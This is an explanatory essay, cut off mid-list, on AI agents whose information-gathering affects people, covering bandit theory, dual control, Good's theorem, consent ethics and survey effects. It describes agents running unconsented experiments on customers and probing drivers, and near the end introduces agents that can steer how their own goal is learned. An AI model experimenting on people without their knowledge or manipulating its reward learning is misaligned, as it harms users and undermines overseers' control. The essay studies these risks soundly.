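# When an AI System's Information Gathering Is Itself a Consequential Intervention

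## What does it mean for gathering information to be an intervention?

Gathering information is an intervention when it also changes the person or system the information is about. For example, a doctor who gives a patient a new drug to see whether it works also exposes the patient to the drug's effects. Medicine and engineering have long faced this problem, and it now arises with AI agents. These are programs, usually built around a large language model, that pursue a task by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or calling another company's service. An agent that lacks a fact can often get it by taking an action, but that action may have effects well beyond revealing the fact.

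Suppose a company that sells sleep-tracking watches uses an agent for customer support. The agent reads a server log to find out why the app keeps crashing. This doesn't change the log, but it uses a little computing time and reduces privacy if the log holds personal data. Then the agent asks a customer whether he slept badly before he bought the watch. The question takes him a few seconds to answer and might make him worry about his sleep. Later the agent gives an untested bedtime routine to one in ten of the customers who complain of insomnia, and after a week compares their sleep with everyone else's. Some of the customers given the routine may sleep worse and then drive to work tired.

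Each of these is a probe, meaning any action an agent takes at least partly to learn something. Most probes also serve another purpose. The bedtime routine is both an experiment and advice, and the customer who follows it will be just as tired whichever the agent intended.

### Exploration, exploitation and the bandit problem

An agent explores when it chooses an option to learn about it, and exploits when it chooses the option that looks best now. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a conflict between the two, in which exploration can make a web service worse for its current user while improving it in the long run.

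Mathematicians study the conflict as a bandit problem, named after a slang term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs, chooses one at each turn, and sees only what that machine pays.

Suppose an agent has recommended bedtime routine A to 100 people, 60 of whom slept better, and routine B to two people, neither of whom did. If the agent always picks the option with the better record, it will keep recommending A, because B's record can only improve if somebody tries B. But if B in fact helps 80 people in 100, there was a 1-in-25 chance that it would fail both times. In that case, about 200 fewer of the next thousand customers will sleep better than if the agent had recommended B. This shortfall is called regret, the difference between the total reward from the best possible policy and the total the agent actually got.

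But B might really help only 40 in 100. Then for every five people who try it, one on average loses a good night that A would have given. The agent cannot tell which case is true without giving B to more people, because the log records only what happened to the people who got A and not what B would have done for them.

### One action, two jobs

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses from a set of options. By 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had encountered the same conflict in a more general form in control theory, the engineering of steering a system, such as a rocket or a chemical plant, by using measurements of its behaviour to adjust its inputs. Feldbaum observed that when a system is not fully understood, its controller has to steer it and also disturb it to learn how it responds. He called this dual control. A driver in an unfamiliar car does this by braking early, which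 both slows the car and shows how strong the brakes are.

Probing has no benefit when the controller learns the same thing whatever it does. Carrying an umbrella, for example, doesn't improve anyone's knowledge of the weather. In such systems the controller can, in the words of *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), "estimate as if it never acts, and act as if it never learns." When the controller's actions do affect what it can find out, engineers call this a dual effect. Uncertainty about the system then gives the controller a reason to use small, careful inputs (caution) and an opposing reason to use large, revealing ones (probing).

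Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked the conflict through on a system small enough to follow by hand. Its state x moves by the rule

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) + c + v(k)

where u is the controller's input, v is random noise, and a and c are known. The controller gets two moves. It pays for large inputs and for letting x stray from zero. It does not know b, the strength of its own input, and starts with a best guess and a measure of how far off that guess may be. Bar-Shalom and Tse split the expected cost of the opening move into three terms:

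J = J(deterministic) + J(caution) + J(probing)

The deterministic term is roughly the cost if the best guess were correct. In the plotted case, the caution term rises with the size of the input, because a larger input makes the result more uncertain when b is poorly known. The probing term falls, because a larger input gives a better estimate of b in time for the second move. The controller searches for the input that minimizes the sum of the three terms.

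In that case, a controller that takes its best guess as the truth opens with an input of 2.53. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate opening and found that the best was 1.63, a more cautious input. They judged that caution outweighed probing in six of their seven cases. One of the six looks doubtful, because when straying after the first move carried no penalty, the best opening was 0.85 against a best-guess 0.34, which looks a lot more like probing. In the remaining case the best guess for b was zero, which gave the controller no indication of whether its input would push the state up or down. Four of the five approximate methods they compared applied no input, which revealed nothing about b and led to an expected cost of 24.10. An opening input of 1.67 reduced the expected cost to 17.60, even though its direction was as likely to be wrong as right.

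So caution alone can prevent learning. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the same problem in a controller that allows for its uncertainty but looks only one step ahead. Such a controller can end up never acting, and so never learning, even when the system is far from where it ought to be. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) recounts Feldbaum's point that a controller that probes too much to identify the system may not control it satisfactorily. Computing the optimal dual controller is, according to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026), intractable in general, so engineers use approximations. Even good approximations can produce poor choices. In one case, Bar-Shalom and Tse's method opened with 1.33 when 1.63 was best, and did slightly worse than a simpler rule that ignored future learning.

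This applies only partly to people, because caution in control theory protects the controller's own objective. If a test input spoils a batch at a chemical plant, the loss counts because the plant's owner included it in the cost function. Unlike the plant, a customer who sleeps badly for a week has a stake in how she is treated, but the cost function includes her bad week only if somebody decided that it should.

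### Autonomous experiments on people

Companies were experimenting on their users long before AI agents existed. In an ordinary A/B test, engineers randomly split visitors between two versions of a page and keep the version that does better. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) grant that large-scale testing of this kind was not new, but they thought autonomous experimentation systems were. AI techniques had made these systems possible, and companies were already trying them out on a massive scale.

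*AExGym* (2024), which presents a collection of test problems for adaptive experiments, explains that these experiments shift more of their subjects towards the promising options as data come in. Once such an experiment is running, the software assigns each new user to an option without an engineer making the choice, and the experiment need not have an end date.

Bird and colleagues thought autonomous experimentation was an urgent concern because it was reaching infrastructure that large populations depend on, such as transportation and healthcare. Somebody who dislikes being tested on can leave a social network more easily than a hospital. They also argued that some common ways of reducing harm are hard to apply to autonomous experiments. Consent may be one example, because it is hard to describe a study to a participant when the system hasn't yet selected what it will try. Microsoft complained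 in its description of the project, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), that there was very little debate, even among scientists, about how these experiments work and how they affect people.

In the slides for a November 2016 talk on the paper, the group set out three principles: respect for persons, which they explained as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimizing risk to users; and justice, or distributing that risk fairly. These are the standard principles of American research ethics, so the comparison with medicine was present from the start.

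The argument dates from 2016, when the typical system was a bandit algorithm choosing from a list of options that engineers had written. The worry is harder to dismiss now because an agent built on a language model can write the options too. It can make up the bedtime routine, word the question and pick the server to query, and it may do all this in the middle of some other task, without anyone having labelled any of it an experiment.

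### Sorting the effects, and who gains

"Exploration has costs" is too coarse to argue with, because the costs differ in kind. Four kinds of effect are worth keeping apart:

- Cost to the subject. The person probed gets a worse option than she would otherwise have had, or loses time, money or privacy.
- Change in the thing measured. A question about sleep can make someone lie awake thinking about sleep, and his answer then describes a person whom the question has already altered.
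- Irreversible loss, which nobody can undo at acceptable cost. An agent that tests whether a delete command works on files with no backup has found out, once.
- Harm to third parties. A navigation service that wants to know how long a side street takes at rush hour has to send drivers down it, and the people who live there get the traffic.

A single probe can have all four effects, and they call for different remedies. Compensation may be enough for a lost hour but is useless for a deleted archive, and an apology to the driver doesn't undo the effects on the street.

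It also matters who benefits from the information. Sometimes the person probed does, as when a doctor tests a patient for an allergy before prescribing. Sometimes only later users do, since most people who try the bedtime routine will have had their bad week before the agent knows enough to advise anyone. Sometimes the developer benefits and the customers may not, as when the agent varies how warmly it writes to see which tone keeps people subscribed. Many probes benefit more than one of these parties, which makes it easy to justify a test the developer wanted by pointing to its benefit to users.

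In the middle case, Raghavan and colleagues treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because an algorithm would pass over the option that looks best now only for the future users' sake. This burden can fall unevenly. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) separates the total burden of exploration from how groups share it, and points out that a generic learning rule guarantees nothing about how it is shared. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the same concern about subgroups of patients. In recommender systems, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) found that pushing unfamiliar items equally hard at everyone can burden some users more than others.

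Raghavan and colleagues prove that collecting data from more users can leave some of them worse off. Their example, inspired by the problem of giving driving directions to different populations, has a majority and a minority of users, served by a standard algorithm that rates each option by the best case its data allow and picks the highest. When the algorithm serves the minority alone, the minority's total regret stays below a fixed ceiling however many users arrive. When it serves everybody, the minority's regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users means roughly ten times the regret. In a slight variation of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can get the better of the two outcomes every time. The example is artificial, but one policy in it is best for everyone, so the harm comes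 from the process of exploring and not from a conflict of interest between the groups.

### The question of limits

One option is to forbid an agent to explore, that is, to act on people and systems in order to learn from them. Such an agent always does what looks best for the person in front of it, so it imposes nothing on her for anyone else's sake. It is also cheaper to build. Raghavan and colleagues proved that when users differ enough from one another, this policy learns almost as well as any other, because the variety among users supplies the information that deliberate exploration would have provided. Without that variety it can fail badly, as with the agent that gave up on routine B after two people.

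A deeper problem with "never explore" is that untested options reach people anyway. A post in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) discusses an imaginary chief executive who suspects that her staff save too little for retirement, and thinks a letter telling each of them what colleagues of the same age save would help. If she sends it to everyone, savings may go up or down, and she will never know whether the letter contributed. If she sends it to a random half, she can find out. Sending it to everyone doesn't look like an experiment, but it exposes twice as many people to the untested letter. The same problem arises with machines, because their designers often cannot say in advance how they will behave. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) describes a team using rescue robots to search a building after a gas leak. The team must choose between slow robots that can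 communicate over long distances and fast ones that cannot, and she argues that nobody can tell which will do better before sending them in.

The other answer is to explore whenever the expected improvement in later decisions (the value of information) exceeds the expected loss from exploring. Bar-Shalom and Tse's controller works this way, and the rule is hard to fault for a chemical plant. When exploring affects people, though, an average doesn't show whether a thousand customers each lost a minute or one of them lost her job, or whether the people harmed are the ones who benefit. In medicine, a favorable average is not enough. The usual condition for randomly assigning patients to treatments is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better, however useful the results might be to future patients.

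A defender of averages can reply that these objections only show that some harms were given too little weight. If irreversible loss and harm to bystanders count for enough, the same rule will refuse the probes that everyone thinks it should refuse. That may be mathematically correct, but somebody has to choose the weights. With an autonomous agent, that may be the agent itself, estimating in the middle of a task how much a bad week matters to a customer who doesn't know she is in an experiment.

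## How much is information worth when getting it has effects?

The rule of exploring whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss goes back to a theorem about a simpler case, in which gathering information uses no resources and has no effect on the world. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that, in this case, looking at the information before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value and often raises it.

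Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor who knows only that a champion jockey will ride a horse named Eclipse can work out a probability that it will win. If she also knows a good deal about the track and the other horses, she will get a different probability. Both are correct given the evidence behind them, so Ayer asked why she should prefer the one based on more evidence. Others had found an answer before Good, according to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved much the same result in a two-page note, which another philosopher found in his archive in 1986.

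### Why free information helps on average

The theorem needs a proof because true information can make a decision worse. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone deciding whether to go out on a day that is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying in is worth 8 units whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she should stay in. If she learns that it won't rain, the average for going out rises to 10, and she goes. But if the day turns out windy, she gets 6, whereas without the information she would have stayed in and got 8.

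Good's theorem is about the average over everything she might learn. Two times in three, she learns that it won't rain and goes out, which is worth 10 on average. Otherwise she stays in, which is worth 8. Her overall average is about 9.3 with the forecast, compared with 8 if she decides without it.

The proof works the same way for any decision. Write P(h) for the probability of each possible state of the world h, and u(a, h) for how well option a turns out in that state. Someone who decides now gets the best average that any single option offers:

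V(now) = max over a of Σₕ P(h)·u(a, h)

Someone who first sees a result e, and then picks the best option given e, gets

V(look) = Σₑ P(e) · [max over a of Σₕ P(h | e)·u(a, h)]

P(e) times P(h | e) is just the probability that h and e are both true, so this is the same as

V(look) = Σₑ [max over a of Σₕ P(h and e)·u(a, h)]

Now let a* be the best option for someone who decides now. Splitting its average up by result gives

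V(now) = Σₑ [Σₕ P(h and e)·u(a*, h)]

For each result e, the best option given e does at least as well as a*, because anyone who looks can still choose a*. Adding up over all the results gives V(look) ≥ V(now). The two are equal only if a* remains a best choice whatever the result, in which case looking neither helps nor hurts.

### What the proof assumes

The reasoning in that last sentence can fail for an agent that runs experiments. The agent can still choose a* after looking, but the proof also requires a* to be worth as much as it was before. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explicitly require that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of an available act depends, though it may change what the observer believes about those events. Pettigrew finds a similar assumption in the decision theory that Good used, where a person's choice has no effect on which state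 the world is in.

Checking a forecast meets the condition because it doesn't change the weather. Jumping on a slope to find out whether the snow will hold does not meet it, because the jump can make the snow slide.

For probes like hers, the sum needs another term. Write V(use) for the value of probing and then using the result, and V(ignore) for the value of probing and then throwing the result away. Then

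V(use) − V(now) = [V(use) − V(ignore)] + [V(ignore) − V(now)]

The first bracket is the value of the information. Both of its parts describe the world after the probe, so Good's proof applies and the bracket is never negative. The other bracket is the effect of the probe itself, which can be good or bad and of any size. The skier's jump may tell her what she wanted to know, but that information is of little use to her if the jump sets off a slide that catches her.

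The theorem can fail even when gathering information doesn't change the world but is only evidence about it. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) discusses a case in which a psychologist predicts whether a subject will peek into a white box, then leaves one coin in that box and another in a black box. If he predicts a peek, he places the coin in the black box heads up, and his predictions are right 60% of the time. Peeking into the white box cannot turn the other coin over, but deciding to peek gives the subject evidence that it lies heads up. Under both of the leading theories of rational choice, it can be irrational to accept free information when looking is itself evidence of this kind. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz shows that an amended theory avoids this result, but the amendment covers only acts that indicate how the world is, so it doesn't help an agent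 whose information gathering changes the world.

Other people's reactions can have the same effect as the skier's jump. In some games, a player does better by refusing free information about the state of play, because her opponent would choose differently if he knew she had it.

The theorem also depends on how well the decision-maker handles what she learns. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good assumed she is certain she will update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. If she is not certain of this, she can rationally turn down free information. Ahmed and Salow give an example in which she follows the rule and still loses. She glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of sixty positions, and she can judge its position only to within one. For 60 cents each, she can buy bets that the position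 is odd or even, and a winning bet pays a dollar. Before looking, she would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, her glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, two of which are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so she can tell in advance that looking will cost her 60 cents.

Finally, Good assumed that the person choosing maximizes expected utility. Many people would take a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but often the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No one who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences, and Ahmed and Salow show that someone with both will sometimes want to choose without looking at the evidence first.

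A developer can address these last problems by building an agent that weighs evidence carefully and maximizes averages, but it is much harder to build one whose experiments don't affect the people in them.

### Two kinds of bedtime advice

Take the sleep-watch company's support agent again, with new numbers. Advice A helps 60% of the customers who get it. Advice B is new, and is equally likely to help 80% or 30%. On average B helps 55%, so an agent whose only goal is to help the next customer will give her A.

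Now suppose that the agent can give B to 20 customers, and that their results settle whether B is good or bad. (This is close to realistic. If the agent accepts B when at least 11 of the 20 sleep better, it will reject a good B about once in 400 trials and accept a bad one about once in 60.) On average, the trial helps 20 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 1 fewer customer than giving all 20 A. Afterwards the agent gives everyone B if B is good and A if it isn't, which helps 80% or 60% of them, an average of 70%. Giving everyone A would help 60%, so the agent helps an average of 0.10 more customers for each later customer, and the trial increases the expected total helped if there are more than 10 later customers.

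In a second version of the example, the trial can also harm customers. If B is bad, each trial customer is so tired the next day that the company counts the harm as equal to failing to help ten customers. The expected harm is 20 × 10 × ½ = 100, which brings the total expected loss to 101, so the trial is now worth running only if there are more than 1,010 later customers. A large company will have that many, so the agent should run the trial if it simply adds up gains and losses.

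The harm and the benefit occur in different cases, though. If B is bad, 20 people have a terrible day, and everyone after them gets A, as they would have without the trial. Later customers gain only if B is good, in which case nobody is harmed. The company can justify the trial beforehand by averaging over both cases, but it would be harder to justify afterwards to the 20 people for whom B turned out badly.

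Suppose instead that B does no special harm, but customers hear that the company tests advice on them. Some stop following its advice, and A and B both help 12 fewer people in every 100 from then on. If B is good, it now helps 68%. If B is bad, the agent falls back on A, which now helps 48%. The average is 58%, which is worse than the 60% before the trial. With 1,000 later customers the trial leaves 21 fewer people helped, and with a million it leaves 20,001 fewer. A trial that causes a drop of more than 10 points is not worth running, however many customers come later, because each of them loses more from the distrust than she gains from the knowledge.

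Good's theorem still holds after the trial has done its harm. If the agent ignored the result, it would keep giving A, which now helps 48%, so using the result still adds 10 points. The trial is a net loss because its other effect takes away 12 points.

An agent could easily overlook this. Distrust lowers the success of A and B equally, so if B is good it will still beat A by 20 points, and the agent will record a successful experiment. It could notice the drop only by comparing A's results before and after the trial, and a change of season might explain that difference just as well.

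### The case for exploring boldly

There is a good argument that people and machines explore too little. Askell (2017) made it in *The Moral Value of Information*, to an audience of people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The argument depends on what she calls the resilience of a probability, meaning how stable somebody expects it to be as new evidence comes in. Someone who knows nothing about a coin should give it a 50% chance of landing heads, and so should someone who has flipped it a million times and seen about half a million heads. But five heads in a row should shift the first person's estimate a good deal and the second person's hardly at all.

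Askell argues that when two options have the same expected value, the one with less evidence is the better investment, because we learn more from trying it. People tend instead to treat a lack of evidence as a mark against an option. She makes the case at greater length in a book chapter, *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (2019).

Askell's example involves two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart. Drug A gives 10 more years of life to a patient with one disease and does nothing for the other. Drug B does the reverse. If a patient is equally likely to have either disease, each drug is worth 5 expected years. Drug C is new. It extends life by either 2 years or 10, whichever disease the patient has, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Its average of 6 years makes it the best choice, and the doctor is already prescribing it.

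A $5,000 trial would show whether C is worth 10 years or only 2. If it is worth 10, the doctor keeps using C. If it is worth 2, the doctor switches back to A or B, and each later patient gains 3 years. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the trial adds 1.5 expected years per later patient. Each treatment costs $100, so the $5,000 could instead pay for 50 more courses of C, worth 300 expected years. The trial is therefore the better use of the money if there are more than 200 later patients. Askell puts the threshold at 2,000, ten times higher than her own numbers require.

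Askell expects exploring to be especially worthwhile when an option's value is very uncertain, when people can use the answer many times, and when finding out takes few resources. An agent that talks to millions of customers can reuse an answer far more often than a donor can, so the argument should be stronger for the agent in that respect, but it is weaker in another. Askell's trial costs only money, and her patients would have been taking drug C anyway. The support agent has to give people something they would not otherwise have had, and they bear some of the burden of the experiment.

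Refusing to explore also has a downside, which can grow with the number of people served. A greedy agent, which always picks the option with the better record, can permanently abandon the better option after a little bad luck, as with bedtime routine B earlier. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy rule usually loses nothing after its first trials. But with probability at least 0.01, it never finds the best option, and its regret then grows in proportion to time.

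Starting with more data doesn't reliably prevent this. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) presents what it describes as the first general results on how greedy choice fails in bandit problems. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that greedy choice can fail with substantial probability even after many initial samples, and that some chance of failure is typical when the learner has a fixed list of separate options. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that in some problems the greedy learner gets permanently stuck on a decoy, an inferior option whose results never lead it to switch. Exceptions include the case of sufficiently varied users discussed earlier, and problems with so many options that a greedy learner is likely to find a good one.

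A learner that does explore will have to give some people the worse option, and there is a known minimum. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound, which *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) restates. Take any rule that learns well whatever the true success rates happen to be. Over a long run of T choices, it must pick each inferior option at least about

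log(T) / KL

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the inferior option would reveal that it is not the best one. For an option that works half the time, beside one that works 60% of the time,

KL = 0.5·ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so with 10,000 customers about 450 must get the worse option, which means about 45 fewer successes. With a million customers, the number who must get it rises only to about 680, or less than one in a thousand. Larger differences take fewer customers to detect, so if the worse option worked 30% of the time, about 50 customers in 10,000 would be enough.

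These figures are useful only for long runs. For 100 customers, the formula gives 226 inferior choices, which is impossible. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) shows that regret grows linearly at first, and that the Lai–Robbins bound describes it realistically only when T is extremely large. Lai and Robbins also found a rule that reaches their bound in the long run by rating each option at the highest value consistent with its data. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best.

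This supports the case for exploration, because the share of people who get the worse option shrinks towards zero as the population grows. But the bound limits only how many people get the worse option, not how much it harms them, so it is the same for a dull film and a dangerous drug if the success rates are the same.

### Training language models to explore

Some developers are now training agents to explore more. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) blame many failures of language-model agents on premature exploitation, which means that an agent in an unfamiliar setting acts on what it learned in training instead of finding out how things work there. They tested agents in three text simulations of household chores, science experiments and crafting objects from hidden recipes. For each simulation, they listed what a competent explorer should discover, such as places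 it could reach and objects it could use, and measured the share that each agent found.

With 100 steps and no task to complete, the small open model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded it only for completing tasks, it found 18.8%. Larger commercial models did better without any special training. GPT-4.1 found 49.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model tested, found 89.5%.

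Ye and colleagues then added one session of free exploration to the training for every five attempts at a task, with a reward equal to the share of the list the model discovered. Qwen3-4B's average success rate on tasks rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2%, and reached 79.5% when the agent also explored each environment before receiving its task. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the corresponding rates were 68.4%, 70.9% and 73.1%. The trained agents also got stuck less, with the rate of repeated actions among failed attempts falling from 63.4% to 24.9%.

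Exploring first did not always help. Without this training, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 23.4% of tasks when it started straight away and on 21.2% when it explored beforehand. In another test, notes from only ten steps of exploration made the agent that received them less successful. The exploration didn't use up any of the agent's attempts at the task, so by Good's theorem it should have done no harm. Neth's point about updating probably explains the result, since a model that cannot make good use of what it finds may do better without it. Ye and colleagues describe what shallow exploration produces as noise.

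The exploration reward gave an agent credit for each thing it discovered, with no penalty for side effects. That is reasonable in a text simulation, where no one is affected and no mistake is fatal. The experiments did not test how such an agent would behave in a live system with many customers, where the same actions that earned the 80-point score would also lead to angry complaints.

### Adding up sets no ceiling

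In the bedtime example, the gain grows with the number of later customers, while the harm falls on 20 people however many customers there are. Write H for the harm to each trial customer if B is bad, measured in helped customers, and N for the number of later customers. The trial pays when

0.10·N > 1 + 10·H

or in other words when N is more than 10 + 100·H. With H at 10 this gives the earlier figure of 1,010. Suppose that a bad B causes a permanent injury, which the company counts as equal to 10,000 customers not helped. Then the trial pays with just over a million later customers. With 100 million, H can be almost a million. Whatever finite value the company gives to an injury, or to a death, some number of slightly better nights will outweigh it. Giving extra weight to severe harm raises the number of customers needed without changing this.

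Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have several replies, some of them good. One is that a ceiling also harms people. If B is good and the agent never tests it, 20 in every 100 later customers will sleep badly when they would have slept well with B, which is 20 million people out of 100 million customers. None of them agreed to go without B, and it seems odd to ignore them just because nobody can identify them.

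Another reply is that a company with a million customers should look for the least harmful way to get the same answer, rather than choose between this trial and none. In the example a bad B harms everyone who tries it, so the agent could give B to one customer and wait a day. The expected harm falls from 100 to 5, and the trial is worth running with about 50 later customers instead of 1,010. An agent that carefully added up benefits and harms would never run the original version. Starting with one customer helps a lot in practice, but only if the harm appears quickly. If it took a year to appear, the agent would have to wait a year between customers or expose many of them at once.

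The deepest reply appeals to what the customers themselves would choose. If the agent picks the 20 at random from 100,020 customers, each customer has about a 1-in-5,000 chance of being in the trial. With H at 10, her expected gain from belonging to a company that runs the trial is about 0.099 of a successful night's advice, so it is in her interest to want the trial before she knows who is in it. The argument still holds if H and the number of customers rise together, because the risk to each person shrinks as the population grows. People routinely accept small risks of terrible harm for modest benefits, such as when they drive across town for better bread.

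That is a serious answer to the charge that adding up harms and benefits sacrifices the few to the many. But it works only if the people who bear the risk also stand to gain, and if they are chosen at random. An agent may not choose at random. It might try new advice on customers with free accounts, who cost the company least if they leave, or on those who complain most, because they are the ones talking to it. Someone who cancels her account after a bad week gets nothing from the improved advice. The driver, unlike the trial customer, also decided to take part, and averaging the risks doesn't remove that difference. The real disagreement between consequentialists and their critics is probably over whether the difference matters when the risk is tiny.

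Even if we accept all of these replies, a more practical worry remains. When N is very large, the decision depends almost entirely on small numbers that the agent has to estimate. If there are 100 million later customers and the agent overestimates the benefit to each by one tenth of a percentage point, it overestimates the number of customers helped by 100,000. That error is about enough to offset the expected harm of the trial in which a bad B permanently injures all 20 people. To measure a success rate near 60% with a standard error of one tenth of a percentage point, the agent would need results from about 240,000 customers, but it proposes to test 20. An equally small loss of trust would matter just as much and be at least as hard to detect.

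Even a consequentialist who thinks the interests of the few can be outweighed has a reason to want a fixed limit on what an agent may do to them. When an agent has a very large number of customers, a slight error in its estimate of the benefit to each can lead it to almost any answer, and the developer who gave it the task may be hoping for the answer it reaches.

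## Can questions and tests change what people want?

The bedtime example was based on the assumption that customers want to sleep better. But an agent often has to find out what people want, by asking them or by trying something and watching how they respond. Asking people about something can change what they do, and perhaps also what they want. If it does, the agent is learning partly about its own effects.

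### The question-behaviour effect

Asking people about a behaviour can change how often they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. In one experiment, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites another, in which questions about drinking reduced alcohol consumption by 18% a year later.

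Most effects are smaller. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would do something anyway, an effect of that size means nine or ten more people in every hundred do it. The average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. When Wood and colleagues corrected for studies that were probably missing, the estimate fell to 0.15.

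*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomized trials about health. Across 43 trials with more than 100,000 people, the average effect was 0.06, or two or three people in a hundred. The average was much the same in the trials with a low risk of bias. But in six trials, the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Those six averaged −0.02, no detectable effect, while the other 37 averaged 0.09.

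The six registered trials deserve the most weight, so a typical health questionnaire probably has very little effect on the average person who fills it in. But the trials don't rule out an effect that matters at scale, because their results varied more than chance would explain and the margin of error on their average reaches 0.04. If the true effect were that large and an agent asked a million customers about a habit that half of them already had, the question would change the behavior of about 16,000 of them.

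Other evidence doesn't depend on self-reports. In *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) ran five field studies in which they surveyed a random subset of participants and later measured everyone's behavior. In the three health studies, surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the uptake of medical insurance. In the two studies of small loans, surveys had no detectable effect on borrowing.

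In one of the studies, in the Philippines, surveyed households were 25% more likely to take out insurance, even when the offer came months after the interview. The economist Jed Friedman discusses possible reasons in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*. Of the survey's hundreds of questions, at most six were about insurance, and none asked what the household intended to do. Zwane and colleagues suspect that the survey reminded people of something they had neglected, whereas borrowing may already have been on their minds.

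Zwane and colleagues found that frequent questions about diarrhoea also biased estimates of how much a cleaner water source helped. Households interviewed every two weeks were much more likely to chlorinate their water than those interviewed twice a year, so a cleaner source presumably helped them less.

None of this shows that questions change what people want. A family that buys insurance after a survey may have wanted it all along. But an agent that learns preferences by watching behaviour can't easily tell whether a question changed what someone wants or only prompted them to act on it. Suppose the sleep-watch company's agent asks a customer whether she has thought about going to bed earlier, and she then goes to bed earlier for a week. The agent may record that she prefers early nights, when the question only reminded her to have them.

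### A car that tests other drivers

A probe can also be physical. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a self-driving car to find out whether a nearby human driver was paying attention. The car could nudge into her lane, brake slightly in front of her, or inch forward at an intersection. An attentive driver will usually react, but a distracted one may not.

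The car assigns a probability to each possibility and favours movements that should reduce its uncertainty. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, and that nine in ten attentive drivers slow down when it nudges into their lane, but only two in ten distracted ones do. If the driver slows down, the probability that she is attentive rises to 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to 11%. If the car had stayed in its own lane, both kinds of driver would have kept going and it would have learned almost nothing. Sadigh and colleagues also rewarded the car for ordinary goals such as avoiding collisions, so that it wouldn't cause a crash to find out whether a driver was attentive.

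They tested this in a driving simulator with eight people in their twenties, who played a phone game during some of the runs. The probing car judged their attention more accurately than a car that only watched. It also backed off when a driver seemed distracted, by returning to its lane or braking less. With such a small, young group and no real traffic, the study shows that the method can work, but not how other drivers would feel about it.

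The car's model assumes that the driver's state stays the same. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false, since a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes her. The car would then correctly conclude that she is aggressive, but it could not represent that it had made her so. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) tested a similar method in simulation and still left relaxing this assumption to later researchers.

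*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers cars that can talk to the person inside to clarify a request, explain a maneuver or prepare them to take the wheel. Feng argues that such a car helps to shape the behaviour it observes, so older findings about attention and trust may not apply. For example, if the car asks a drowsy driver whether she is alert, the question may rouse her briefly, so that she says yes but soon becomes drowsy again.

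### An agent that chooses whom to ask

Making a driver angry doesn't benefit the car, but some agents can benefit from changing the answer. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. The goal is a reward function, which scores every possible course of events. A learning process uses what the agent has done and seen to assign probabilities to the different reward functions, and the agent tries to score well on the one it ends up with.

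Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and accepts the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child will score 10 if the answer is "banker" and only 1 if it is "doctor". How much power the child has depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking either of them reveals something already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.
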